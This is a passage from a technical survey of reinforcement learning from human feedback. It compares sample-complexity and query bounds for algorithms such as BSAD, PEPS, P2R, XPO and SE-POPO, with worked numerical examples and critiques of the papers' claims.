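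In RLHF, "model-free" can also mean that a method has no reward model. Two-stage RLHF with PPO has a reward model but no transition model. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced PEPS, which learns the transitions but no reward. BSAD learns neither, so it is model-free in the strictest sense. DPO has no separate reward model, but Zhang, Wei and Ying count it as a method that infers a reward, because its loss does so implicitly through the Bradley–Terry model.

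### How BSAD works

BSAD (Batched Sequential Action Dueling) is for episodic Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Each trajectory has an expected reward between 0 and $D$. This reward need not be a sum of per-step rewards, so in general a learner might have to try about $A^H$ sequences of actions, which is 10 billion for ten actions and ten steps. Zhang, Wei and Ying avoid this by assuming that a single policy is best from every state at every step.

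The algorithm starts with the last step and works backwards. Once it has settled every step after step $l$, it handles step $l$ as follows:

1. **Explore.** In the steps before $l$, the learner picks actions that lead to states it has rarely visited. This needs no human feedback.
2. **Collect two batches.** In each state at step $l$, the learner picks a favourite, an action that may still be the best given the results so far. It takes this action on $M$ visits, following the settled policy afterwards. It then does the same for $M$ visits with a challenger, the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the favourite.
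3. **Compare.** A human looks at both batches and names the one with the higher average reward.
4. **Stop.** The duels end when every state has an action that, with high confidence, wins at least half its comparisons with each of the others. The learner fixes these actions and moves to step $l-1$.

Because the later steps are already optimal, the reward that follows an action is an unbiased estimate of the action's long-run value. The stopping rule lets the learner move on quickly when the best actions are easy to identify.

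If $M$ is large enough, BSAD finds the optimal policy with high probability within

$$K = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3 S A^3 M \log(1/\delta)}{\bar\Delta^2\, p^2}\right)$$

episodes. Here $\delta$ sets the permitted failure probability. $\bar\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which a best action's chance of winning a batch comparison exceeds one half. To find $p$, take for each state and step the highest probability with which any policy can reach that state at that step; $p$ is the lowest of these probabilities. In the proof, the duels contribute two of the three factors of $A$ and exploration contributes the third. Each human judgement requires $2M$ episodes, so the number of judgements is at most $K/(2M)$.

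### When a single comparison favours the worse action

Zhang, Wei and Ying assume that the labeller always names the batch with the higher average reward. Such a labeller can still mislead a learner that compares one trajectory at a time. In their example, one action usually leads to a slightly worse outcome than the other, but occasionally to an excellent one. Suppose it gives a reward of 10 with probability 10% and 0.9 otherwise, for an average of 1.81, while the other action always gives 1. The first action is better on average, but it loses 90% of single comparisons.

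A batch of trajectories from the first action has the higher average if it contains enough excellent outcomes. One such outcome is enough for every batch size in the table below except the largest. The last column gives $M/\bar\Delta^2$, the part of the bound that depends on the batch size.

| Batch size $M$ | Chance that the better action wins | $M/\bar\Delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | The learner picks the worse action |
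| 4 | 34% | The learner picks the worse action |
| 7 | 52% | 14,900 |
| 24 | 92% | 136 |
| 152 | Over 99.99% | 608 |

Zhang, Wei and Ying prove that a batch size of order $D^2/\Delta^2$ is enough in general, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in long-run value between a best action and any other. In this example, $D^2/\Delta^2$ is 152, but batches of 7 already favour the better action.

The learner has to choose the batch size without knowing $\Delta$, and if the batches are too small it can settle on the wrong policy. If they are large enough for the labeller to be nearly always right, $\bar\Delta$ is close to one half, and the bound on the number of judgements no longer depends on $\Delta$. A smaller $\Delta$ then requires larger batches but no more judgements. With $D = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, each batch contains on the order of 10,000 trajectories, and the labeller must correctly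 decide which of two such batches has the higher average. Zhang, Wei and Ying argue that comparing batches should not be much harder than comparing single trajectories as long as the batches are not "unbearably large". This is plausible for batches of five or ten short responses, but the theorem may require far larger ones.

### Five bounds in one table

Zhang, Wei and Ying compare BSAD with four other algorithms. MOCA, from *Beyond No Regret* (2021), and Q-learning both learn from rewards. P2R, by Wang and colleagues, is an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm learn from comparisons. The table below gives the algorithms' bounds without logarithmic factors, followed by their values for 100 states, ten actions and ten steps.

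| Algorithm | Learns from | Transition model | Finds | Published bound | With $S=100$, $A=10$, $H=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | Rewards | Yes | Best policy | $H^3SA/(\Delta^2 p)$ | $10^6/(\Delta^2 p)$ |
| Q-learning | Rewards | No | $\epsilon$-optimal policy | $H^4SA/\epsilon^2$ | $10^7/\epsilon^2$ |
| P2R with Q-learning | Comparisons | No | $\epsilon$-optimal policy | $H^4SA/\epsilon^2$ | $10^7/\epsilon^2$ |
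| PEPS | Comparisons | Yes | $\epsilon$-optimal policy | $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2 + S^4H^3/\epsilon$ | $10^7/\epsilon^2 + 10^{11}/\epsilon$ |
| BSAD | Batch comparisons | No | Best policy | $H^3MSA^3/(\bar\Delta^2p^2)$ | $10^8 M/(\bar\Delta^2p^2)$ |

The bounds for BSAD and P2R are on the number of episodes, while the bound for PEPS is on the number of steps. None of them is on the number of human judgements. For PEPS, Xu and colleagues scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, whereas for P2R, Wang and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step. With ten steps, an error of 0.1 is therefore 10% of the maximum total reward for PEPS and 1% for P2R. In the PEPS paper, $S$ is the number of states across all steps, while in the P2R and BSAD papers it is the number available at each step.

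The targets also differ. BSAD and MOCA look for the exact best policy, so they have to distinguish actions whose values are almost equal and choose correctly even in states they can seldom reach. An algorithm that only needs an $\epsilon$-optimal policy doesn't have to do either. If the smallest difference in value, $\Delta$, is 0.001 and the permitted error, $\epsilon$, is 0.1, then $1/\Delta^2$ is a million and $1/\epsilon^2$ is 100.

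With ten actions, $A^3$ is 1,000 and $A$ is 10, so BSAD's bound has an extra factor of 100 from the actions alone. Part of this may come from its duelling method. Xu and colleagues use a method that finds the best of $A$ actions with a number of comparisons proportional to $A$ instead of $A^2$, but it relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which BSAD does not need. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) defines this condition as requiring that, if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z by at least the larger of those two margins.

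BSAD uses less memory than PEPS. According to Zhang, Wei and Ying, BSAD stores on the order of $SA^2$ numbers and PEPS stores on the order of $S^2A^2$, which is 10,000 against 1 million here. The PEPS figure may be too high, since a table of transition probabilities has $S^2A$ entries, or 100,000, and records of duels at every state add only 10,000. PEPS also does not have to learn transitions. Xu and colleagues use a model-based algorithm for exploration but note that other algorithms would work, and Zhang, Wei and Ying run a model-free version of PEPS in their experiment.

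The second term in the PEPS bound is easy to overlook because it grows only as $1/\epsilon$. In the paper by Xu and colleagues, this term also contains a factor of $A$, which the comparison table omits. With that factor, the term is $10^{12}/\epsilon$, which exceeds the first term unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.00001.

Xu and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that needs fewer comparisons but more steps. With the same numbers, and ignoring the second term, it needs $10^5/\epsilon^2$ comparisons and $10^8/\epsilon^3$ steps. The version in the table needs $10^6/\epsilon^2$ comparisons and $10^7/\epsilon^2$ steps. A team that pays a lot for labels and little for simulation would prefer the version with fewer comparisons, which Zhang, Wei and Ying leave out.

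#### The experiment

Zhang, Wei and Ying tested BSAD on a two-step environment based on their example, with an excellent outcome worth 10. With batches of 2 and 4, BSAD settled on a worse policy, as the calculation above predicts. With larger batches it found the best one, and the number of samples it needed first fell and then rose as the batches grew. It learned almost as well as Q-learning with the true rewards, and better than P2R and REGIME, the reward-agnostic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues. The running times on one processor were:

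| Algorithm | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| BSAD | 171 |
| PEPS, model-free version with batches | 179 |
| Q-learning with true rewards | 1,090 |
| REGIME | 4,614 |
| P2R with Q-learning | 5,898 |

The BSAD paper attributes the slowness of P2R and REGIME to fitting a reward model. This can't explain the whole difference, because Q-learning fits no reward model and still took six times as long as BSAD. The environment was also chosen so that single comparisons favour the wrong action, and it has only two actions, so the factor of $A^3$ hardly matters.

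### Is RLHF almost no harder?

With a batch size of order $D^2/\Delta^2$, BSAD's bound becomes

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3SA^3D^2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2p^2}\right)$$

Zhang, Wei and Ying base their claim on the similarity between this bound and MOCA's, but this bound is larger by a factor of $A^2D^2/p$. With ten actions, a total reward of at most 10, and a state that no policy reaches more than 10% of the time, the factor is at least 100,000. They acknowledge extra factors that are polynomial in $A$ and $H$, but do not mention $1/p$.

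Both results are upper bounds, so they do not show that learning from comparisons takes 100,000 times as many episodes. Their similarity is also not evidence that the two problems are about equally hard. Such evidence would require an upper bound for RLHF close to a lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning.

#### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues' P2R gives better support for the claim. It connects the human to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, P2R checks whether these functions roughly agree on the difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, P2R returns this difference without asking the human. Otherwise, the human compares the two trajectories many times, and P2R estimates the difference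 from how often each one wins, then discards the functions that no longer fit.

The reinforcement learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in the rewards. Wang and colleagues show that this requirement is not an obstacle when states and actions are few enough to list. The algorithm then needs exactly as many interactions with the environment as its guarantee for slightly wrong rewards requires. This result is stronger than showing that two upper bounds are similar, because the argument applies to any suitable algorithm, and any improvement to that algorithm's guarantee carries over immediately.

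With a good model-based algorithm, P2R needs on the order of $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient? An Extended Analysis* (2020) reports that in ordinary reinforcement learning, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ over $T$ steps on some problem. This lower bound also corresponds to $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. In this setting, RLHF therefore needs no more interactions than reinforcement learning with rewards, up to constants and logarithms.

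The human judgements are an additional cost, since ordinary reinforcement learning needs none. Wang and colleagues bound their number by

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into winning probabilities. Wang and colleagues emphasise that this number does not grow with the number of interactions, but it can still be much larger. Suppose labellers compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so that $\alpha$ is about 0.2 for the Bradley–Terry curve. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps, the bounds are $10^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $2.6\times 10^9/\epsilon^2$ judgements, or 2,600 judgements per episode. For whole trajectories with rewards up to 10, $1/\alpha^2$ rises from about 26 to about 485 million.

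At least part of the high number of queries is probably due to the proof. When every state and action has its own reward, it is enough to compare each of the $SA$ state-action pairs with the reference about $H^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ times, up to logarithms. This would remove one factor of $SA$, which is 1,000 here. Wang and colleagues attribute the high number to treating the reinforcement-learning algorithm as a black box, and expect algorithms designed for comparisons to need fewer queries.

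#### Two impossibility results

P2R also requires a known link function, the curve that relates differences in reward to winning probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with only two candidate curves.

Suppose labellers prefer outcome X to Y 73% of the time, Y to Z 62% of the time, and X to Z 82% of the time. A risky action leads to X with probability 40% and to Z otherwise, while a safe action always leads to Y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for X is 1 higher than for Y, and the reward for Y is 0.49 higher than for Z. The risky action is then better on average by $0.4 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 0.49$, or about 0.11. But a different link function, the curve that maps reward differences to preference probabilities, could produce the same percentages from differences of 1 and 0.8, and then the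 risky action is worse by 0.08. More comparisons of these outcomes would only confirm the percentages, so they could not show which action is better. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) addresses learning with an unknown link function. Any guarantee for this case needs an assumption or a kind of feedback that the impossibility result does not cover.

The other result concerns curves with no minimum slope, such as that of a labeller who always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward. BSAD's labeller behaves this way when the batch size is 1. In the earlier example, such a labeller ranks 10 above 1 and 1 above 0.9. If the excellent outcome were worth only 1.1, the labeller's answers would be the same, but the risky action would average 0.92 and would no longer be the best. BSAD avoids this problem by comparing averages, which reveals how large the differences are. In both cases the difficulty comes from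 chance in the environment. If each action had a fixed outcome, the order of the outcomes would be enough to identify the best action.

#### Which lower bounds carry over

If a learner can simulate comparisons from the rewards it sees, lower bounds on interactions in ordinary reinforcement learning also apply to RLHF.

Zhang, Wei and Ying's setting can violate this condition. They allow a trajectory's reward to be random but assume the human judges its expected reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 55%, another does so with probability 45%, and both otherwise give 0. A learner that sees only the rewards needs many trials to tell which action is better, but the human gives the right answer at once. RLHF would then be easier than ordinary reinforcement learning. Lower bounds still carry over to this setting if all the randomness in the hard problems used to prove them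 is in the transitions.

A lower bound on interactions also does not imply a lower bound on human judgements, because a learner can explore without asking for any. Proving that many judgements are necessary requires a problem whose rewards are hard to learn. For example, the problem might have many equally likely starting states, each with actions whose rewards differ only slightly, so that labellers have to compare the actions in each state separately.

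Xu and colleagues give lower bounds of order $HSA/\epsilon^2$ steps and $SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. The version of PEPS that saves comparisons has an upper bound of order $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, which matches the lower bound in $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$ but is larger by a factor of $H^2$, or 100 when an episode has ten steps. Its step bound is far above the lower bound. P2R is near the limit on interactions, but its query bound is very large. Showing that RLHF adds only the unavoidable number of judgements would require an algorithm close to both limits under the same assumptions. Zhang, Wei and Ying prove only an upper bound for BSAD, so it is unknown whether the number of episodes it needs really grows as $A^3$.

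### How a lower bound settled a similar question about Q-learning

Q-learning once had the same kind of unexplained gap. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) study a setting with no fixed last step, where rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. In each round, a simulator gives the learner one sample for every state-action pair.

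The best possible algorithm needs on the order of $h^3SA/\epsilon^2$ samples, and model-based methods achieve this. The best known upper bound for Q-learning was $h^5SA/\epsilon^2$, which is 10,000 times as large when $h$ is 100. Either Q-learning needed more samples than the best possible algorithm, or the upper bound was higher than necessary.

Li, Cai and colleagues lowered the upper bound for Q-learning to $h^4SA/\epsilon^2$. They also constructed a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs at least $h^4/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for the usual ways of setting the learning rate. Of the two extra factors of $h$ in the earlier upper bound (each 100 when $h = 100$), one therefore came from the proofs and the other comes from the algorithm.

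The algorithm is inefficient because it overestimates values. Q-learning estimates the value of a state by taking the largest of its estimates for the actions there. When these estimates are noisy, the largest one tends to be too high, and the error passes on to earlier states. When there is only one action, there is no maximum to take, and Li, Cai and colleagues prove that the method achieves the optimal $h^3$.

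Their result also changed how ordinary Q-learning compares with a variant called speedy Q-learning, which uses twice the computation and memory. Speedy Q-learning had appeared to need fewer samples because its upper bound was proportional to $h^4$, while the bound for ordinary Q-learning was then $h^5$. The new proof lowered the bound for ordinary Q-learning to order $h^4$. Variance-reduced Q-learning has an upper bound proportional to $h^3$, which is below the lower bound for ordinary Q-learning, so it provably needs fewer samples in the worst case when the horizon is long. It is also model-free, so the extra factor of $h$ in ordinary Q-learning is not due to the lack of a transition model.

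The corresponding gap in the episodic setting of BSAD is smaller. Jin and colleagues proved that the regret of Q-learning there is at most of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, which is $\sqrt{H}$ times the lower bound. But the extended analysis of 2020 also gives a term of order $\sqrt{H^9S^3A^3}$, which grows only logarithmically with $T$. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, this term is the larger of the two for the first $10^{12}$ steps.

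### Are reward models unnecessary?

BSAD provably finds the best policy without a reward model in a small enough environment, but this does not show that reward models are a disadvantage. P2R, which infers a reward, has the better dependence on the number of actions in Zhang, Wei and Ying's own table. They also object that, in practice, reward models overfit and become unreliable on responses unlike those in the data. These problems are real, but BSAD avoids them by estimating every state separately, so it cannot use what it learns in one state to choose better in another, as a reward model can. A reward model can also have a statistical advantage over DPO when the reward depends on few features.

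Circular preferences are another possible argument against reward models. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that rewards can reproduce the winner of every majority vote between responses if and only if those votes contain no cycle. BSAD cannot handle cycles because it also assumes that each trajectory has an underlying reward. Wang and colleagues handle them by looking for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. When preferences depend only on the final state, the learner can find one by running two copies of an algorithm against each other. That algorithm must handle rewards that an opponent chooses, which is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

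#### Zeroth-order methods

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) drops the requirement that states and actions fit in a table. The learner changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, and people compare trajectories from the old and new policies. If the link function is known, the new policy's win rate gives an estimate of how much better it is. The learner then moves the parameters in that direction if the change helped, and in the opposite direction if it hurt. The method is called zeroth-order because it estimates the slope from differences in value without computing derivatives. It works when transitions are random, which DPO's derivation does not cover.

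The guarantee is for reaching a stationary policy, one that no small change of parameters improves noticeably. Such a policy may still be far from the best. Up to constants, the remaining error is at most

$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{Hd\sqrt d}{\sqrt N}$$

where $d$ is the number of policy parameters, $T$ the number of updates, $N$ the number of random directions per update and $M$ the number of human judgements per pair of trajectories. To bring each term down to $\epsilon$, the learner needs a total of about $H^3d^8/\epsilon^5$ judgements, leaving out logarithms. With only ten parameters, one step and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $10^{13}$.

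Later papers extend the approach to safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to limits on harm. A primal-dual method, as in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raises the penalty for breaking a limit when the policy breaks it, so policies may be unsafe during training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every policy they run to stay within the limits. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they prove that their method finds an approximately optimal policy from

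$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^6} + \frac{d^3}{\epsilon^5}\right) \text{ trajectories and } \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^8} + \frac{d^5}{\epsilon^7}\right) \text{ human judgements}$$

They point out that the leading terms do not depend on $d$, and that $1/\epsilon^6$ is also the best known rate for safe exploration with explicit rewards. By their account, human feedback adds only a factor of $1/\epsilon^2$ for the people who judge each trajectory, or 100 judgements per trajectory at $\epsilon = 0.1$. As with P2R, the guarantee is no worse than with rewards in the number of interactions, but much worse in the number of judgements. However, the terms without $d$ dominate only when $\epsilon$ is very small. With eight parameters, the query bound at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is about $3.3 \times 10^{11}$, nearly all of it from the term with $d^5$, which stays larger until $\epsilon$ falls below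 0.00003.

In their language-model experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues trained eight parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model and froze the rest. Their method raised the average helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without breaking the safety limit. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies during training broke the limit.

With the settings Chen, Huang and colleagues used, a full run of 300 updates requires about 157 million judgements, whereas InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. The researchers simulated the judgements with existing reward and cost models, whose scores the learner never saw. The algorithm needs no reward model, but in practice only a model could supply that many judgements.

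## How much the bounds should count when an algorithm must run at scale

A sample-complexity bound covers only the amount of data an algorithm needs. Using the algorithm on a large language model also takes computation, memory and engineering, and an algorithm is scalable if these requirements stay manageable. Engineering alone can determine whether a team uses an algorithm. Chen and colleagues write that academic and open-source groups have trouble adopting PPO because its results are hard to reproduce, it is sensitive to its settings and it needs a lot of computing.

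### Steps that nobody can carry out

Many algorithms with good bounds maintain a confidence set, which contains every policy or reward function consistent with the comparisons so far. Even a small problem has too many policies to list. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to assign an action to every state at every step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the list through dynamic programming, which finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This requires a reward for each step. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun explain why dynamic programming is hard to use with comparisons of whole trajectories. If a two-step trajectory has a total reward of 1, the steps might be worth 1 and 0, or 0.5 each. The comparisons therefore constrain the rewards of whole trajectories,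 and searching a confidence set defined by such constraints takes time exponential in the length of the episode.

Other algorithms choose what to compare by solving

$$\max_{\pi,\,\pi'}\; \big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi] \,\big\|_{M}$$

where $\phi$ gives the features and the matrix $M$ puts more weight on directions that the data have tested least. The best choice for one policy depends on the other policy, and the quantity is not a sum of per-step rewards, so dynamic programming doesn't apply. Wu and Sun say it is unclear how to compute this maximum even when all states and actions fit in a table.

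Bonuses built for linear models need a $d \times d$ matrix to record which directions the data cover. For the 1,280 last-layer features of GPT-2 Large, the matrix has 1.6 million entries, which is easy to store. If every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model is trainable and counts as a feature, the matrix has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Storage is also a problem for tabular algorithms. BSAD uses less memory than PEPS but still needs entries for every state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token openings.

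According to Chen and colleagues, papers with intractable algorithms often test heuristic variants, which the theorem doesn't cover. But a strong bound doesn't always require a complicated algorithm. Wu and colleagues point out that greedy sampling, for example, needs no confidence bounds.

### Wu and Sun's randomized algorithm

Wu and Sun designed an algorithm with data, computation and human queries all in mind. It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. In each episode, it does the following:

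1. Fit the reward weights to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Add random noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that the comparisons have tested less.
3. Find the best policy for the noisy reward by working backwards from the last step, with similar noise in the estimates of future value.
4. Run this policy and the previous episode's policy once each.
5. Draw pairs of noisy reward functions. If they disagree by more than a threshold $u$, on average, about the difference in reward between the two trajectories, ask a human to compare them. Otherwise ask nothing.

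Wu and Sun's algorithm adds noise to the reward instead of an optimistic bonus. The noise occasionally makes a little-tested action look good, so the learner tries it. Dynamic programming still works because the noisy reward is a sum of per-step rewards, unlike a bonus for uncertainty about a whole trajectory. With Bradley–Terry preferences, the running time is polynomial in $d$, the number of actions and the number of steps $H$. Wu and Sun describe the algorithm as the first, even for tabular problems, to combine polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

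Up to logarithms, the regret and the number of queries over $T$ episodes are at most

$$u\sqrt{d}\,T + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d^4\gamma^4}{u^2}$$

where $\gamma$ grows with the range of the rewards. This corrects the comparison by Qi and colleagues discussed earlier, which multiplied $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}$ by $\sqrt{T}$. In the published theorem, that term does not grow with $T$. With 100 features and ten steps, and leaving out $\gamma$, the regret bound falls below the trivial limit after about $10^{21}$ episodes instead of $10^{43}$, so it is still uninformative in practice. The query bound is no better. For Bradley–Terry preferences and total rewards of up to 10, it is at least $5\times 10^{16}/u^2$, and the algorithm never asks more than one question per episode anyway.

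The relation between regret and queries is more useful. If $u = T^{-c}$ for some $c$ up to 1/2, regret grows as $T^{1-c}$ and queries as $T^{2c}$. Over a million episodes, and ignoring all other factors, a learner could make a million queries and have a regret of 1,000, or make 1,000 queries and have a regret of about 32,000. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues which shows that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff in the worst case. The bounds match only in $T$, and Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose.

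A language model doesn't satisfy the linear assumption. For richer models, Wu and Sun give a second algorithm, which samples a reward function and a transition model from a posterior distribution. Computing the posterior exactly is the bottleneck, and the usual approximation is to train several models on resampled data. The algorithms also compare the new policy with an older one and ask a human only when several reward models disagree, and both features are easy to use at any scale.

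### An exploration term in the DPO loss

XPO avoids confidence sets and bonus matrices with what Xie and colleagues call a one-line change to online DPO. The change follows from the exact solution of the KL-regularized problem. Let $\pi_r$ be the best policy for a reward function $r$, and $J^*(r)$ its regularized reward. Averaging the formula for the reward over the reference policy's responses gives

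$$J^*(r) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;=\; -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_r(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The left-hand side is the predicted improvement, under $r$, over the reference policy's average reward. Being optimistic about this improvement therefore means giving less probability to the reference policy's usual responses. XPO adds $\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$ to the DPO loss, where $\tilde y_i$ are the responses already drawn from the reference policy. A gradient step needs only the probabilities of recorded responses, which a language model computes anyway.

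The theorem for XPO, however, assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of this loss after every comparison. For policies that are linear in their features apart from normalisation, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. But the new term is concave, so the sum may have many local minima.

### Lower bounds on computation

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much computation exploration needs, and count it separately from data. Data are the rewards the learner asks for, and computation is the number of responses it samples from the model. Their policies have the form

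$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $d$ features. The learner sees numerical rewards, though the main algorithms extend to comparisons.

One of their theorems, which applies to XPO, assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, an unproven but widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. Under this assumption, no algorithm can be both data-efficient and fast on every problem if it draws all the responses to be judged from policies of the form above. In the hard problem, the features encode a logical formula. Every such policy almost always gives the same useless response unless its weights satisfy a large share of the formula's clauses, and finding such weights is the hard logic problem. XPO is data-efficient and explores in this way, so if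 the conjecture holds, nobody can run it both exactly and quickly on all such problems. The features of a real language model may be much easier to work with, and gradient descent may work well on them, but XPO's theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A further theorem shows that good coverage, which XPO doesn't need in order to save data, is necessary for saving computation. With rewards scaled to a range of 1, a learner that queries fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must on some problem draw a number of samples of at least the order

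$$\min\Big(e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\Big)$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above the reference policy's. The hard problem has one hidden good response. The learner can search the $d$-dimensional space of weights for a policy that gives it, or sample from the reference policy about $C$ times until it turns up. For 4,096 features, the bound is largest at $\beta = 1/16$, where it is about 3,000 samples. It becomes prohibitive only with many more features and a weaker penalty.

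Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that gets around the theorem about XPO by choosing among samples from the reference policy. It draws many pairs of responses, but asks for rewards only when a pair's features differ in a direction that the earlier pairs have not covered. It then explores with a modified policy, which ignores estimated rewards in directions that are still uncertain. To sample from this policy, it draws from the reference policy and rejects most of the results. Up to logarithms and the failure probability, its costs are

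$$T_{\text{data}} = \frac{R^2 d^2}{\beta\,\min(\epsilon,\beta)}, \qquad T_{\text{comp}} = \frac{C R^2}{\beta^2}\; T_{\text{data}}^2$$

where $R$ is the reward range. Foster and colleagues say that this matches their lower bound, and it does in $C$. But with 100 features, $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the guarantee is 10 million rewards and $10^{19}$ sampled responses. Each response from the finished policy also takes on the order of $C$ samples from the reference policy, so serving users would cost about 1,000 times as much as with an ordinary model.

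Exploring token by token can reduce the dependence on the coverage factor $C$. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of any next token, $C$ for a response of 100 tokens can still reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A multi-step version of SpannerSampling replaces $C$ with the factor for a single token, which is 2 here. This requires the best policy to have the right form at every token and the learner to be able to restart generation from any earlier point.

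Three papers from 2026 study how much this kind of access helps. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* proves lower bounds on how often a learner must call the model if it can't restart from a prefix it chooses. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* analyses a simplified language model and finds that policy gradients efficiently improve responses that the base model already gives with reasonable probability. Going much beyond those responses can take a number of reward queries exponential in response length, though rewards for individual steps can help. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* studies search at inference time, without training. Even with an approximate reward model, the number of samples needed is exponential in response length in the worst case, unless the reward model's scores for partial responses are nearly consistent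 from one token to the next.

### SE-POPO as analysed and as trained

Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-SFT, using four graphics processors. The algorithm they trained differs from the one in their theorem in nearly every respect:

| | In the theorem | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | About $R$ stages, with many updates in each | Three iterations |
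| Second response | From a sampler fixed for the stage | From the current policy, like the first |
| Comparisons in the loss | All from the stage so far | Only those from the current iteration |
| Reference policy | Fixed | Replaced after every iteration |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.1 |
| Exploration bonus | Probability of beating the sampler | A simplified version, and none in the third iteration |
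| Judge | A person with Bradley–Terry preferences | A reward model |

The full bonus requires new responses from the policy at every gradient step, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. Reweighting old responses instead gave very poor results. They therefore dropped the part of the bonus that depends on new responses and kept

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

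where $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ is the sampler. They prove that, leaving out $\alpha$, this differs from the full bonus by at most $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence, which is harmless when $\beta$ is tiny. At $\beta = 0.1$ it may not be. If the best response has 300 tokens and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/2, the divergence is 208 and the permitted difference is about 10, while the bonus itself lies between 0 and 1.

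The most important difference is in how the baselines collect data. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO and XPO with the same code and sampling method, and changed only the loss. In theory, SE-POPO avoids the exponential factor by replacing its sampler as it improves, while XPO keeps comparing with the original reference policy. In the experiment, all three methods replaced the sampler after every iteration, so the comparison doesn't test this difference.

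#### The results

| After three iterations | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts like those in training | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, same judge | 91.30 | 91.80 | 92.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The reward model that supplied the training labels also scored the first two rows. A different judge, usually GPT-4o, scored the public benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. SE-POPO has the best score in every row that measures quality. It came first in four of nine academic tests, DPO in three and XPO in two.

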